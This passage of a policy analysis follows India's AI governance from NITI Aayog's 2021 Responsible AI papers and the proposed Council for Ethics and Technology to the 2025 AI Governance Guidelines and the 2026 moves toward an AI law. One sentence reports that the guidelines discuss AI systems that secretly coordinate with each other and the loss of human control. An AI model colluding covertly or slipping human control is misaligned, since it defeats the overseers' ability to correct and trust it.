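The draft included a model membership. The committee would have a chairperson and a secretary from the organisation, along with experts in data science, law, the sector concerned, and social science or ethics. At least one member would represent the people with a stake in the system. Members could not have conflicts of interest, and the committee as a whole would be accountable for adherence to the principles.

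In the final paper, NITI Aayog says only that an expert mechanism "may be formulated", depending on the project, to ensure compliance with the principles. The mechanism could include technical, legal, sector and social science experts. The paper drops the stakeholders' representative, the whistleblower protection and the committee's accountability. The CET would write the operating procedures for expert committees later.

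The draft was not binding either, since its wording was that a committee "may be constituted". But a department that wanted a committee could have copied the draft's terms of reference, whereas the final paper contains very little it could use. Part 1's self-assessment guide also recommends an ethics committee, but without the whistleblower duty.

### Companies and research institutions

NITI Aayog suggested that companies use internal ethics boards, self-assessment guides and external audits. Until more detailed standards existed, companies could start from the seven principles and consult outside specialists and representatives of people their products might affect. Start-ups could keep costs down by putting one of their leaders in charge of responsible AI and using online courses and open tools. These steps cost little, but they don't show customers whether a product treats people fairly.

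Under the enforcement draft, a company with a high-risk use would have shown compliance either by declaring that it followed the rules or by having an independent third party audit it, depending on the level of risk. NASSCOM replied that India still needed to develop a market of qualified auditors and asked the proposed council to work on this. The final paper keeps external audits as an option but no longer sets out how a company would prove compliance for a high-risk use.

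NITI Aayog was also inconsistent about whether such uses would carry duties at all. It recommends "mandatory adherence to the principles for high-risk AI" in the paper's conclusion, and the introduction is similar. In the chapter on companies, however, it writes that the government "may mandate" responsible practices for these uses. That chapter contains the actual proposal, so it is probably the better guide to NITI Aayog's position.

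In 2020 NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, began to require authors to discuss the wider effects of their work. NITI Aayog proposed that the government monitor experiments like this and "consider" requiring impact statements from the AI research it funds, but the paper's conclusion recommends including impact assessment. NITI Aayog also wanted ethics taught in AI courses, starting at school, and noted that India's research ethics rules mostly covered clinical and biomedical work. Universities with review boards could extend them to AI and add reviewers from the humanities and social sciences.

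### The Council for Ethics and Technology

The CET would advise the whole government on the ethics of technology. NITI Aayog wanted it to be independent and to represent every group with a stake in AI. The paper lists ten kinds of member: experts in computer science and AI, law, the relevant sectors, the humanities and social sciences, the environment, national security and cybersecurity, along with representatives of civil society, industry and standards bodies. The enforcement draft had not included the experts in the environment, national security and cybersecurity.

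This is a broader mix than some earlier government bodies had. ORF noted that the four AI committees MeitY set up in 2018 included no legal experts or social scientists. But ORF criticised the lack of membership criteria for the CET. NITI Aayog does not say how many seats each group would have, so industry could have one seat or a majority. It also does not say who would appoint the members or pay for the council, or whether a law would establish it. A ministry that controlled the appointments and the budget could easily undermine the council's independence.

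The CET's remit would cover all digital technology, because AI works alongside other technologies that raise similar problems. NITI Aayog mentions sensor networks that warn of disasters, which must be reliable, and virtual reality devices that collect data on their users' location. The council could form subgroups for particular technologies and sectors, but this is still a lot of work for one advisory body. The NITI Aayog draft had called for dedicated resources for each of the council's tasks, but the final proposal does not include this condition.

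One task was to keep the principles up to date. Part 2 names trade, security and the environmental impact of training models as subjects that a revision might cover. The enforcement draft put managing and updating the principles first on its list of the council's jobs. The final paper calls for a "custodian" of the principles and says that the chapter will later identify a mechanism. The CET is evidently that mechanism, but the section on the council does not expressly give it the job or explain who would approve a revision.

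The council's work with regulators is clearer. The council would help them identify high-risk uses and write guidelines, point out where their policies conflicted or overlapped, and help ministries draft laws. It would also prepare model procurement documents and ethics review procedures for others to adapt.

States would get similar help. Tamil Nadu already had a policy for evaluating AI systems before public use, and Telangana had a committee to develop guidelines. NITI Aayog wanted to allow such differences but worried that companies might exploit weaker rules in some states. The CET would encourage states to coordinate, but it would have no power to compel them, fine a company, order a regulator to act or stop a department from using a system.

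The two foreign bodies that NITI Aayog used as models were also advisory. Singapore's council advised IMDA, the country's regulator for information and media. It had eleven members and a former attorney-general as chair, according to IMDA's *Composition of the Advisory Council on the Ethical Use of AI* (2018). Britain's Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation had an independent board but sat under a government department.

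The advisory board of Britain's Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation closed on 9 September 2023, according to a notice later added to the web page that lists its members (Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, 2021). By January 2025 the government was moving the work of the centre's successor into other parts of government, according to the Responsible Technology Adoption Unit's *Continuing to drive responsible adoption of technology* (2025). These changes do not prove that the centre failed, since the work may continue, but they show how easily a government can reorganise an advisory body that sits inside a department. NITI Aayog proposed nothing that would have protected the CET from similar reorganisation.

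### Criticism of the weak enforcement

SFLC.in complained that the enforcement draft would operate in a "regulatory vacuum" because no AI law backed it. Like the July draft, it offered harmed citizens no remedy. It also did not explain how the oversight body's role differed from those of the Reserve Bank, SEBI or the proposed data protection authority. The final paper partly resolves the last point by keeping existing regulators in charge and limiting the CET to advice, but it still creates no remedy. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, published five years later, lists the 2021 principles as imposing "no duty on any layer".

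Industry groups had the opposite worry. BSA thought the phrase "enforcement mechanisms" suggested a new regulator and asked NITI Aayog to remove it. NASSCOM's *Niti Aayog proposes Enforcement Mechanism for Responsible AI* (2020) invited its members to consider whether even an advisory oversight body was necessary yet. In the final title, NITI Aayog replaced "Enforcement Mechanisms" with "Operationalizing Principles", though the word "enforcement" still appears in the text. NITI Aayog did not say whether it made the change because of BSA's request.

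Part 2 also left unclear who should carry out its proposals. An opinion piece from late 2019, ThePrint's *Indian case studies talk about AI application*, described NITI Aayog and MeitY as still arguing over who should lead on AI. According to ORF, a committee under the government's principal scientific adviser settled the matter in MeitY's favour in September 2020. Part 2 came out eleven months later, yet assigns most tasks to "the Government" and does not name a ministry to set up the CET. ORF expected MeitY to build on the papers and answer the open questions.

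NITI Aayog was cautious because AI was at an early stage in India, and detailed rules might have become outdated quickly or driven small companies out of the market. ORF agreed that traditional regulation, in which an authority specifies each duty in advance and punishes breaches, would have difficulty keeping up with AI.

Many people in the field still held similar views three years later. *India's Advance on AI Regulation* (Mohanty and Sahu, 2024), which drew on 17 interviews and other discussions with officials, companies and civil society, found broad agreement that India did not need a comprehensive AI law for now and should encourage self-regulation, with extra rules for some high-risk uses. But one scholar called the claim that regulation stifles innovation a "convenient oversimplification" that benefits established companies. There was still disagreement about which binding rules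 India needed and when to introduce them.

These reasons justify delaying a general AI law better than they justify the other gaps. A test for high risk would have helped start-ups, since most could have seen at once that the strict rules did not apply to them. Relying on existing regulators works for securities or insurance, but no regulator comparable to SEBI oversees hiring software or the AI systems that police use. Because the police are part of the state, their systems are among the most likely to threaten fundamental rights.

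The argument for waiting is weakest for procurement, because the government can put conditions in its own contracts without a new law, and those conditions cost nothing to a start-up that does not sell to it. An activist whom Mohanty and Sahu interviewed thought the government's own use of AI needed immediate attention and called for a review of procurement guidelines. Contract terms would still have limits. A department could enforce them against its supplier, but a citizen who wrongly lost a benefit would not be a party to the contract and would need the complaints process that the draft required ethics committees to ensure.

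## What India's later AI governance kept and dropped, 2022 to 2026

### Facial recognition at airports

NITI Aayog chose facial recognition as the first test of its principles. The draft, NITI Aayog's *Responsible AI for All* (2022), came out that November as the third paper in the series. The final version, NITI Aayog's *Responsible AI for All* (2024), is dated April 2024. The Vidhi Centre for Legal Policy, which had contributed to both 2021 papers, wrote it with funding from NITI Aayog. A disclaimer makes Vidhi solely responsible for the findings, so NITI Aayog could publish the recommendations without committing itself to them.

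The paper examines Digi Yatra, a voluntary programme for air passengers. Passengers register on a phone app that stores their travel credentials, and cameras at airport checkpoints then verify their faces. Anyone who prefers not to take part can still show documents to a guard.

In 2021 the foundation that runs Digi Yatra asked NITI Aayog to help find a start-up to build its platform. NITI Aayog set up a committee of specialists in biometrics, law and other fields, which chose accuracy in Indian conditions and privacy by design as the key considerations. NITI Aayog and its partners then ran a competition on that basis. This process, which came before the paper, is the clearest practical effect of the 2021 principles.

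Vidhi compared Digi Yatra's policy with each of the seven principles and found several gaps. Under the policy, face data would be deleted 24 hours after a flight, but the operator could change that setting for security reasons. The operator could also share passenger data with any government agency. A "head of the family" could consent on behalf of other adults, while Vidhi wanted each adult to decide.

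Some of Vidhi's general recommendations are stronger than those in the 2021 papers. Vidhi wanted every government use of facial recognition to pass the Supreme Court's Puttaswamy test, which the privacy principle had left out. It called ethics committees "imperative", whereas Part 2 had made them optional. The committees would set acceptable error rates and publish annual reports on how the state bought and used the technology. Vidhi also suggested an ombudsman for complaints, as Kakkar and Singh had in 2020. Government tenders would have to follow the 2018 strategy and the 2021 papers, and the public would see error rates for different demographic groups.

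The Internet Freedom Foundation objected that the draft did not address the threat from police use of facial recognition, MediaNama reported. The final paper lists several police systems in an annex, and its general recommendations cover them. But its detailed case study is of Digi Yatra, a much milder use. Digi Yatra checks whether passengers are who they say they are, while the police often search for one face among many.

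Suppose the software wrongly matches two different people once in 10,000 comparisons. An impostor at an airport gate faces one comparison and has a 0.01% chance of getting through. If the police compare a photograph with a database of 100,000 other people, they can expect about ten false matches, each of which could make an innocent person a suspect. Digi Yatra was an easy first test for the principles because it makes only one comparison per passenger.

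The paper was also out of date when it appeared. The 2022 draft had urged the government to codify data protection "at the earliest", according to Zee Business' *Government needs to bring codified data protection regime at earliest*. Parliament passed the Digital Personal Data Protection Act in August 2023, but the final version, published eight months later, still described MeitY as working on a framework. Neither Digi Yatra nor any police force was obliged to follow the recommendations.

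### The January 2025 draft

By then, MeitY was preparing its own approach. Balaraman Ravindran of IIT Madras, whose team had worked on both 2021 papers, headed a subcommittee under an advisory group chaired by the government's principal scientific adviser, according to USISPF's *Brifer on MeitYs Report on AI Governance Guidelines* (2025). MeitY published the subcommittee's report on 6 January 2025 and took comments until 27 February.

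According to the Internet Governance Project (2025), a research group, the subcommittee aimed to align its recommendations with the work of NITI Aayog, the OECD (a group of mostly rich countries) and NASSCOM. The subcommittee's principles included privacy and security, "human-centered values" and "do no harm", and "inclusive & sustainable innovation". The Internet Governance Project thought some were too broad and undefined to be of much use.

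The Centre for Internet and Society, which had also commented on NITI Aayog's July 2020 draft, was worried about the OECD's influence. It argued that another of the subcommittee's principles, "digital by design governance", might work in countries where most people are online and literate, but could exclude people on a large scale in India. NITI Aayog had tried to avoid this kind of mismatch by starting from the Indian Constitution.

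### The seven sutras of November 2025

In July 2025 MeitY set up a new drafting committee, again headed by Ravindran, which submitted the *India AI Governance Guidelines* on 5 November. The guidelines contain seven principles called sutras, a Sanskrit word for short rules. The committee adapted them from the FREE-AI (Framework for Responsible and Ethical Enablement of Artificial Intelligence) report, which a Reserve Bank of India committee had published that August. The Reserve Bank's committee had written its sutras for the financial sector, and MeitY's committee reworded them to suit every sector.

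The chapter on principles credits only the Reserve Bank's committee. The preface attributes the vision of "AI for All" to Prime Minister Narendra Modi, although NITI Aayog had used the phrase as its slogan since 2018. A press account carried by LexisNexis said the November text "strips away much of the previous work" by NITI Aayog and the OECD, and called that work foundational to the January draft.

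| NITI Aayog's principles, 2021 | Closest sutra, 2025 | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| Safety and reliability | Safety, Resilience and Sustainability | Adds environmental impact; omits care and compensation after harm |
| Equality; inclusivity and non-discrimination | Fairness and Equity | Combines two principles; omits an affordable way to challenge decisions |
| Privacy and security | None for privacy | The safety sutra covers security |
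| Transparency | Understandable by Design | Asks for explanations; omits outside audits |
| Accountability | Accountability | Assigns responsibility by function, risk and due diligence; omits impact assessments |
| Positive human values | People First (partly) | Emphasises human control; omits social harmony |
| None | Trust is the Foundation | Trust was a reason for the 2018 strategy, but not a principle |
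| None | Innovation over Restraint | New |

Some changes are improvements. NITI Aayog's transparency principle dealt mainly with records and audits, while under the new sutra, systems should come with clear explanations of how they work and what they mean for the user. The sutras also drop the warning against disturbing social harmony, which was easy to misuse.

But the explanations are for "users and regulators". In Part 1, NITI Aayog had widened "users" to cover everyone a system affects. The 2025 committee reversed that change, perhaps unintentionally.

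The committee relied on the 2023 data protection law to protect privacy instead of adding a privacy sutra. A law can impose duties that a principle cannot, but the government had not yet brought this one fully into force in November 2025. The committee also considered it an open question how far the law's exemptions cover AI training on publicly available personal data. A privacy sutra would have given regulators some guidance in the meantime.

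The principle of "Innovation over Restraint" is the clearest break with the 2021 papers. It says that "All other things being equal, responsible innovation should be prioritised over cautionary restraint." Taken literally, it only breaks ties between policies with equal benefits and risks, and such ties are rare. In practice, it matters most when the size of a risk is unknown, because a regulator with no evidence of harm may treat the case as a tie. NITI Aayog favoured neither innovation nor restraint by default and proposed supervised testing for cases where the risk was unknown.

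### Regulation under the guidelines

The approach to regulation changed less than the principles. As in Part 2, existing regulators enforce the rules in their own fields, companies rely on voluntary measures where possible, and developers can test new products in sandboxes. The committee thought India did not need a separate AI law at that stage, but it wanted the government to review existing laws and amend them where they fell short. One example is the law against prenatal sex selection, because AI that reads medical scans could reveal a foetus's sex.

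Liability would depend on a company's function, the level of risk and whether it had taken due care. This resembles NITI Aayog's 2018 proposals for a negligence test and for dividing damages according to responsibility.

Like Part 2, the guidelines contain no test for high risk. The committee left this to a future risk framework for India, based on "empirical evidence of harm". The January draft had proposed a database of AI incidents to help gather such evidence. The Centre for Internet and Society pointed out that a database records harm only after it has happened. The organisation wanted risk assessments before deployment, which Part 1's self-assessment guide had recommended in 2021.

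The guidelines are weaker than Part 2 on procurement. The government's summary, PIB's *India AI Governance Guidelines* (2026), recommends training officials to buy AI well, but it does not recommend making responsible AI practices mandatory in government contracts. The guidelines go further than Part 2 on complaints, because the committee wanted to make accessible grievance systems mandatory.

The guidelines also cover more kinds of AI than NITI Aayog did, which considered only narrow systems. The 2025 committee discussed AI agents that act with little supervision, systems that secretly coordinate with each other, and loss of human control. It called for audit trails and human involvement at critical decision points. These measures at least address general-purpose AI, which the 2021 principles fitted poorly.

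### What replaced the proposed council

The government appears never to have created the Council for Ethics and Technology. PIB's February 2026 summary names MeitY and NITI Aayog as the existing institutions for AI policy and does not mention the council. The guidelines instead recommended three bodies with narrower roles.

The AI Governance Group (AIGG) was to coordinate policy across the government. MeitY's *Government Constitutes AI Governance and Economic Group (AIGEG)* announced its creation under a new name. The IT minister chairs the AIGEG, its members are senior figures from across the government, and a Technology and Policy Expert Committee advises it. The AI Safety Institute, set up under the IndiaAI Mission, carries out research, tests systems, drafts standards and advises regulators.

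The new group is much less independent than the CET was meant to be, because its ministers and officials have to judge policies that their own departments made. If a ministry bought a biased system, for example, the CET could have criticised it publicly at little risk to itself.

The expert committee also has a narrower membership than NITI Aayog proposed for the CET, which was to include civil society, the humanities and the social sciences. The committee consists of representatives of industry and the IITs, India's leading engineering institutes, according to *Govt body plans legal framework for AI companies* (Aryan, 2026). The Centre for Internet and Society had warned about this in its comments on the January 2025 draft, which proposed a technical secretariat with experts from industry. The Centre asked for a cap on industry's share of the places, disclosure of the experts' affiliations,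 and members from civil society.

In return, the AIGEG should be more effective. The CET could only have advised ministries, while the AIGEG is chaired by a minister, who can carry out its decisions through his own ministry. Neither body has the power to fine companies or withdraw products. The AIGEG is probably the better design for coordinating policy, but it is clearly worse for scrutinising the government's own use of AI, and none of the three new bodies fills that gap.

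### How much influence the 2021 papers had

The Digi Yatra competition and Vidhi's paper, both from before November 2025, are the best evidence of the 2021 papers' influence. The January 2025 draft is weaker evidence because it also aimed to align with the OECD and NASSCOM.

Ravindran is the most obvious link between the 2021 work and the later work, but his involvement does not show that the earlier ideas survived, because he headed the committee that replaced NITI Aayog's principles with the Reserve Bank's.

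The similarities between the two lists are weak evidence that NITI Aayog influenced the sutras. The OECD had published principles on fairness, transparency, safety and accountability in May 2019, more than a year before NITI Aayog's first draft, so the sutras could have included them without NITI Aayog's work. Constitutional morality would have been much better evidence, because it was distinctive to NITI Aayog, but the sutras do not mention it.

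Some lawyers still treat the 2021 papers as part of the framework. In its account of the January 2025 report, the law firm Fox Mandal listed both papers and the facial recognition draft among the sources of India's foundational principles for responsible AI. A careful company therefore has reason to read the 2021 papers, but the most recent detailed application of the principles seems to be the facial recognition paper of April 2024.

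### The dispute over the constitutional basis

The Internet Freedom Foundation (IFF) objected to the loss of the constitutional basis before the November guidelines came out. In its comments on the January draft, IFF (2025) noted that NITI Aayog's principles had recognised constitutional morality, while the draft was "largely silent" on how to put it into practice. IFF considered constitutional protections essential because AI was influencing policing, credit scores and welfare, and it warned against relying only on companies to regulate themselves.

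The complaint is fair, but it also applies to NITI Aayog. Part 1 used constitutional morality to justify its principles and never explained how a regulator should apply it. Dropping the doctrine also took away no rights. The right to equality still binds the government, and the 2025 committee included constitutional provisions in its review of existing law. The loss is in how officials think about AI. A department that starts from "Innovation over Restraint" is more likely to ask how soon it can use a system than whether it should use it at all, which it would have to ask if it started from fundamental rights.

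Ravindran defended the light approach of the November guidelines. According to the account carried by LexisNexis, he said the committee had avoided the word "regulation" because it did not want the document to look like "something that throttles AI adoption in India", and that the guidelines were equally about enabling adoption. This is a reasonable answer to companies that fear heavy regulation, but it does not address IFF's main concern, which was people's rights when the state or a lender uses AI on them.

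The committee's better argument was that existing laws could already deal with many of the risks. The committee also accepted that regulators could make some voluntary measures mandatory as the industry matured.

### The move towards a law in 2026

Political support for relying on existing laws weakened within months. On 30 March 2026, in *Impact of Emergence of AI and Related Issues*, Parliament's standing committee on communications and information technology recommended exploring a comprehensive law to prevent the misuse of AI (Toppo, 2026). Its members worried about deepfakes, fraud, cyber threats and AI-based surveillance. They also noted that people often cannot interpret AI models, which is the first risk listed in Part 1.

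By late April the AIGEG existed, and officials told Aryan they expected it to push for a single legal framework for every company offering AI services in India. They also expected it to concentrate funding on a few uses in health, agriculture and education, three of the five sectors NITI Aayog had picked in 2018. The group planned to find out which jobs AI threatened and to support retraining, a subject the 2021 papers had covered in little depth.

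On 8 October the IT minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, promised a consultation paper on AI regulation within a month. IANS's *Govt coming out with paper on AI regulations next month* (2026) reported that he wanted it to focus on safety. He said that India also needed technical solutions because legislation alone could not govern AI. Two weeks later he said that AI's risks now warranted a law, according to EconoTimes' *India Plans Public Consultation on AI Law in Coming Weeks* (2026).

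The paper had still not appeared by 6 December. MeitY attributed the delay to developments in advanced AI models, according to Hindustan Times' *MeitY cites developments in advanced AI models as consultation paper delayed* (2026).
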